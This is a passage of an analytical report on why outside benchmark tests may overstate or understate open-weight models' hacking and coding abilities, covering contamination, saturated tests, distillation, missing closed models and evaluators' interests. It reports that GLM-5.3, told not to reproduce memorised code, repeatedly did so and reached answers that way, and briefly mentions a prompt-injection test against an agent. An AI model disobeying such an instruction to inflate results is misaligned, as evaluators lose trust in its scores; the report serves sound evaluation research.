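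Closed models also benefit from better harnesses, but their developers can retest them and tighten the safeguards if a new technique makes them more dangerous. An evaluator can at least retest an open-weight model with newer tools to see how much the original score now understates the risk. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published such a retest of an older open-weight model.

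## Why might outside tests overestimate open models?

GLM-5.2 scored six points below GPT-5.5 on a public software test but 36 points below it on a private one. Someone who saw only the public result would think the two models were nearly equal.

An outside test can overstate what an open-weight model can do, which exaggerates the danger from anyone who downloads it. It can also understate how far the model lags behind closed models, by leaving out the best closed models or counting their refusals as failures. This second error doesn't change the estimate of what an attacker could do with the open-weight model.

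### Contamination and practice for the test

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include public tests by accident. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. A developer can also raise a score without contamination by training the model on tasks that closely resemble a known test. The model does learn from this practice, but it may learn the test's format better than the skill being tested.

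SWE-Bench Verified is exposed to both problems. CAISI uses 489 of its tasks, which come from 12 popular open-source projects, and the programmers' original fixes are online. PortBench, CAISI's own program-rewriting test, isn't public. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 75.3% ± 2.0 | 41.7% ± 4.5 |
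| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 73.6% ± 2.8 | 43.8% ± 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% ± 1.5 | 60.7% ± 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% ± 1.8 | 78.0% ± 2.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% ± 1.4 | 80.1% ± 2.5 |

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark CAISI calls uncontaminated.

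Contamination could explain this pattern, but so could differences between the tests. SWE-Bench Verified involves repairing an existing program, while PortBench involves writing a whole program in a new language, and open-weight models have also been weaker at long hacking tasks. The pattern also appears in a closed model, Opus 4.8, which beat GPT-5.5 by six points on the public test and trailed it by 17 on the private one. Either contamination affects some closed models as well, or the tests measure different strengths.

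Scores also bunch together near the top of a percentage scale, but this explains only a little of the difference. Treating the scores as success rates, GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times on the private one. To isolate the effect of contamination, an evaluator would need to compare results on SWE-Bench Verified with results on new problems of the same kind, and CAISI doesn't report such a comparison.

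Hacking tests provide more direct evidence of memorization. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had deliberately added to open-source code. Pogorelec reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed. This would help much less with an ordinary flaw, because the remembered version would contain the flaw too.

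The 80% figure overstates the share of false successes, because in some runs the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already made. Irregular has also seen closed models use remembered code, so memorization may inflate every score without changing the lag much. Cutting off internet access doesn't stop models from using remembered code.

In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did and reached correct answers that way. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have counted those runs as successes.

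Public scores seem to be inflated much more for some open-weight models than for others. On Lebovic's ten private hacking scenarios, the largest Qwen 3.5 model did far worse than expected from its public scores, while GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on both public and private tests. Subtracting a fixed amount from every open-weight model's public score therefore wouldn't correct for contamination. Unequal contamination is one suspected reason why private tests have produced longer lags than public ones.

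### Tests that are too easy

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. Models of very different ability then get similar scores. If one model solves 99.7% of the problems, a model with a tenth of its odds of success still solves about 97%. On a test with 58 problems, like CAISI's version of the Stanford Math Tournament, that is a difference of one or two problems.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the three closed models show how much the tests differ in this respect:

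| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 70.5% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench (exploits, without V4 Pro) | 21.4% | 57.2% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 73.6% | 89.6% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad problems) | 73.5% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 90.4% | 95.5% |
| Stanford Math Tournament | 95.0% | 98.7% |

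GLM-5.2 scored almost three points higher than Mythos Preview on the mathematics tournament problems but 36 points lower at developing exploits. A lag calculated from the mathematics score alone would be zero.

Item response theory gives such ties less influence than a plain average does, but it still needs enough hard tasks to separate the strongest models.

### General scores and dangerous skills

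A model can be close to the frontier in general but far behind in a particular dangerous skill. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports the scores in this table for Artificial Analysis's general index. The ExploitBench scores come from Z.ai, except for Kimi K3's, which comes from UK AISI and CAISI.

| Model | General index | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 76.5% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 60 | 54.4% |
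| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 60 | 32% |

The three models are within a point of each other on the general index, but K3's exploit development score was less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anyone who judged K3's hacking ability by its general score would have greatly overestimated it.

General scores are an unreliable measure of dangerous skills because they can underestimate them as well as overestimate them. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a closed model six months older, but comparable in hacking to one only four months older. GLM-5.3 tied with K3 on the general index but was much better at writing exploits. AISI likewise warns that its own results cover only hacking and don't support conclusions about other capabilities.

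Even a test of the right skill can overestimate the danger. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders. In biology, models that beat experts on written tests did not help more novices complete the main laboratory tasks.

### Did Kimi K3 learn from filtered answers?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, as an explanation for K3's uneven results. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has accused Moonshot AI of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable.

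Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking computers. If Moonshot AI did collect answers from Claude, those answers would have included plenty of ordinary programming and general knowledge but few examples of exploit development. K3 could then have come close to Claude on general tests without acquiring Claude's more advanced hacking skills.

This hypothesis is untested. The Decoder argues that the results from UK AISI and CAISI support it, because the institutes switched off the closed models' filters and found skills that ordinary users can hardly reach. Those results show that the skills exist behind the filters, but not what Moonshot AI used for training or whether missing examples caused K3's weakness. Moonshot may have trained K3 less on writing exploits for reasons unrelated to Claude.

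K3's biology results don't fit the simplest version of the idea. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than half of the questions on SecureBio's test of routine laboratory methods, yet K3 scored about as well on that test as GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 could have learned those methods from published science or from a model that refuses less often.

Evidence from other models is also mixed. In April 2026, a White House memorandum said that models built by unauthorized distillation only appear to match their source models, and only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic thinks this was true until a few months before the memorandum but no longer always holds. The example is GLM-5.1, which was allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6 but beat it on the ten private scenarios. If the allegation is true, this result suggests that GLM-5.1 can do more than imitate its source.

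Researchers could test this hypothesis directly by training two copies of the same model on another model's answers, with the hacking answers removed for one copy, and comparing the results. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. If the hypothesis is right, K3's low exploit score is accurate and its general scores are misleading. The weakness might not last, since further training alone greatly improved GLM-5.2's exploit skills.

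### Closed models missing from the comparison

Outside evaluators may underestimate how far an open-weight model trails closed models if they can't test the best closed one. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 36 points below Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations could use. It scored 19 points below GPT-5.5, the next-best closed model in CAISI's table.

Developers may also use a finished model internally for some time before they release it. If they do so for two months, an open-weight model that matches it four months after release is six months behind. A comparison of released models still shows what the public can use, but it underestimates the companies' own lead.

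Chinese companies may hold back strong models as well. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that this was "quite possible" and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise. Such models would matter for comparisons between countries, but they wouldn't make today's open-weight models stronger, since nobody outside those companies can download them.

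Even a released closed model can be missing from a comparison because it refuses the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of SaferAI's hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test, according to The Next Web. SaferAI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in hacking, but it had no complete Opus 4.7 score from that test, so the estimate is weaker evidence than the comparison with GPT-5.5.

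CAISI avoided most of this problem by testing closed models with their system-level safeguards off. An outside group that can't test this way may have to leave a closed model out of its comparison, which makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

### What the testers stand to gain

CAISI is a US agency that evaluates Chinese models while the US and China compete in AI. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 includes Z.ai's revenue and market value, which are unrelated to the model's capabilities. An agency in this position could have reasons to understate a rival's abilities or exaggerate the threat they pose.

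CAISI's methods show little sign of either. It ran GLM-5.2 with the settings and the mathematics prompt that Z.ai recommends. It also published results favorable to the model. In a test of whether hidden instructions in emails and documents could take control of an AI agent, none of the publicly available attacks worked on GLM-5.2. AISI found a matching four-month lag for hacking, but this is less reassuring on this point because Britain is a close partner of the United States and may share its political outlook.

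Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from restrictions on open-weight ones. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking capability available to malicious actors, a conclusion that supports the case for such restrictions. But Anthropic has little commercial reason to announce that a free model nearly matches one it had considered too risky for general release. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3.

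Companies that gain from openness also have interests at stake. Z.ai compared GLM-5.2 with stronger closed models than the one CAISI found it similar to. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models. He argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this claim overstated. SaferAI is a non-profit that doesn't sell models, but it has publicly opposed releasing dangerous capabilities openly.

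Security companies often test models alongside their own products. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives the results of two tests of GLM-5.2, one published by Semgrep and the other by Graphistry, both in June 2026. Semgrep's test covered one kind of flaw, in which a website lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. It used the F1 score, which rewards finding real flaws and penalizes false alarms.

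| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude in a coding tool | The company's own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, one type of website flaw | 39% | 28% and 37% | 53% to 61% |
| Graphistry, capture-the-flag tasks | 28 of 59 | – | 35 of 59, with Claude Opus |

Each company's own system came first. This may well be accurate, because a harness built for the job should help. But both companies also have a reason to publicize a test in which a cheap model does well and their own software does better. GLM-5.2 led the better Claude setup by only two points, while the two Claude setups were nine points apart.

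Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that both tests had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models. In CAISI's broader tests, finished two weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored well behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in hacking. The earlier tests were not wrong, but they were too narrow to support a general claim that the models were on par.

A finding is more convincing when testers with opposing interests reach it separately. Z.ai and Anthropic are competitors, but both found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building exploits. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large improvement.

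Z.ai reports that GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, the same figure The Decoder gives for the earlier test by UK AISI and CAISI. Z.ai may have copied the governments' result instead of running its own test, in which case the match doesn't independently confirm the score.

### How a House report used the findings

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Its foreword cites two findings about GLM-5.3: Anthropic's that it was comparable to Mythos Preview, and CAISI's that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The foreword concludes that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to "remain safely six months behind the American frontier" in areas such as cybersecurity.

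The cited findings don't show that the lag has become much shorter than six months. GLM-5.3's weights came out almost five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by then newer closed models were more than 20 points ahead on ExploitBench. CAISI's ranking compares GLM-5.3 with other open-weight models, so it doesn't measure the gap to closed ones. The conclusion is easier to defend if the emphasis is on "safely", because a model can be six months behind and still be dangerous.

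The passage describes Anthropic only as an American frontier developer, so readers can't tell which company's commercial interests to consider. The trade press headline *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) names the company.

The committees also argue that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This claim is consistent with their warning about GLM-5.3, since a copied capability can do as much harm as an original one, but it fits poorly with the White House memorandum's suggestion that distilled models only look strong on selected tests.

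Much of this dispute is about who is ahead. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far behind they are. For misuse, what a model can do matters more than how far behind it is, because an attacker just needs one that is good enough for the job, regardless of what newer closed models can do.

### Which precautions help?

Private tests are the best protection against contamination, but outsiders can't check the questions or the scoring. Evaluators also have to keep the questions private during testing. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so Z.ai never received the questions. It tested the American models through cloud services, so their providers could in principle see the questions. Private questions can therefore be easier to keep from developers of open-weight models than from developers of closed ones.

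A model is less likely to have memorized flaws that nobody has published, and automatic checks make the results easier to trust. But unpublished flaws are scarce, and each stops being a fresh test once someone publishes it. Evaluators can also read the records of successful runs, as Irregular did, to see whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it.

When testers publish their settings, others can repeat the test and judge whether it was fair. CAISI lists its harness, token budgets and safeguard settings, and it marks the one hacking score it estimated from a sample of tasks. These details don't remove the uncertainty, but readers can use them to see which comparisons are most reliable.

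Joint testing combines the testers' skills and makes it harder for one government's interests to shape the result. UK AISI and CAISI used it for K3, and an international network of measurement bodies met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practices. But a joint test produces one set of results, so a mistake in the shared setup affects everyone who relies on those results. Separate tests of the same model are better at exposing such mistakes, as long as the testers publish enough detail to explain why their scores differ.
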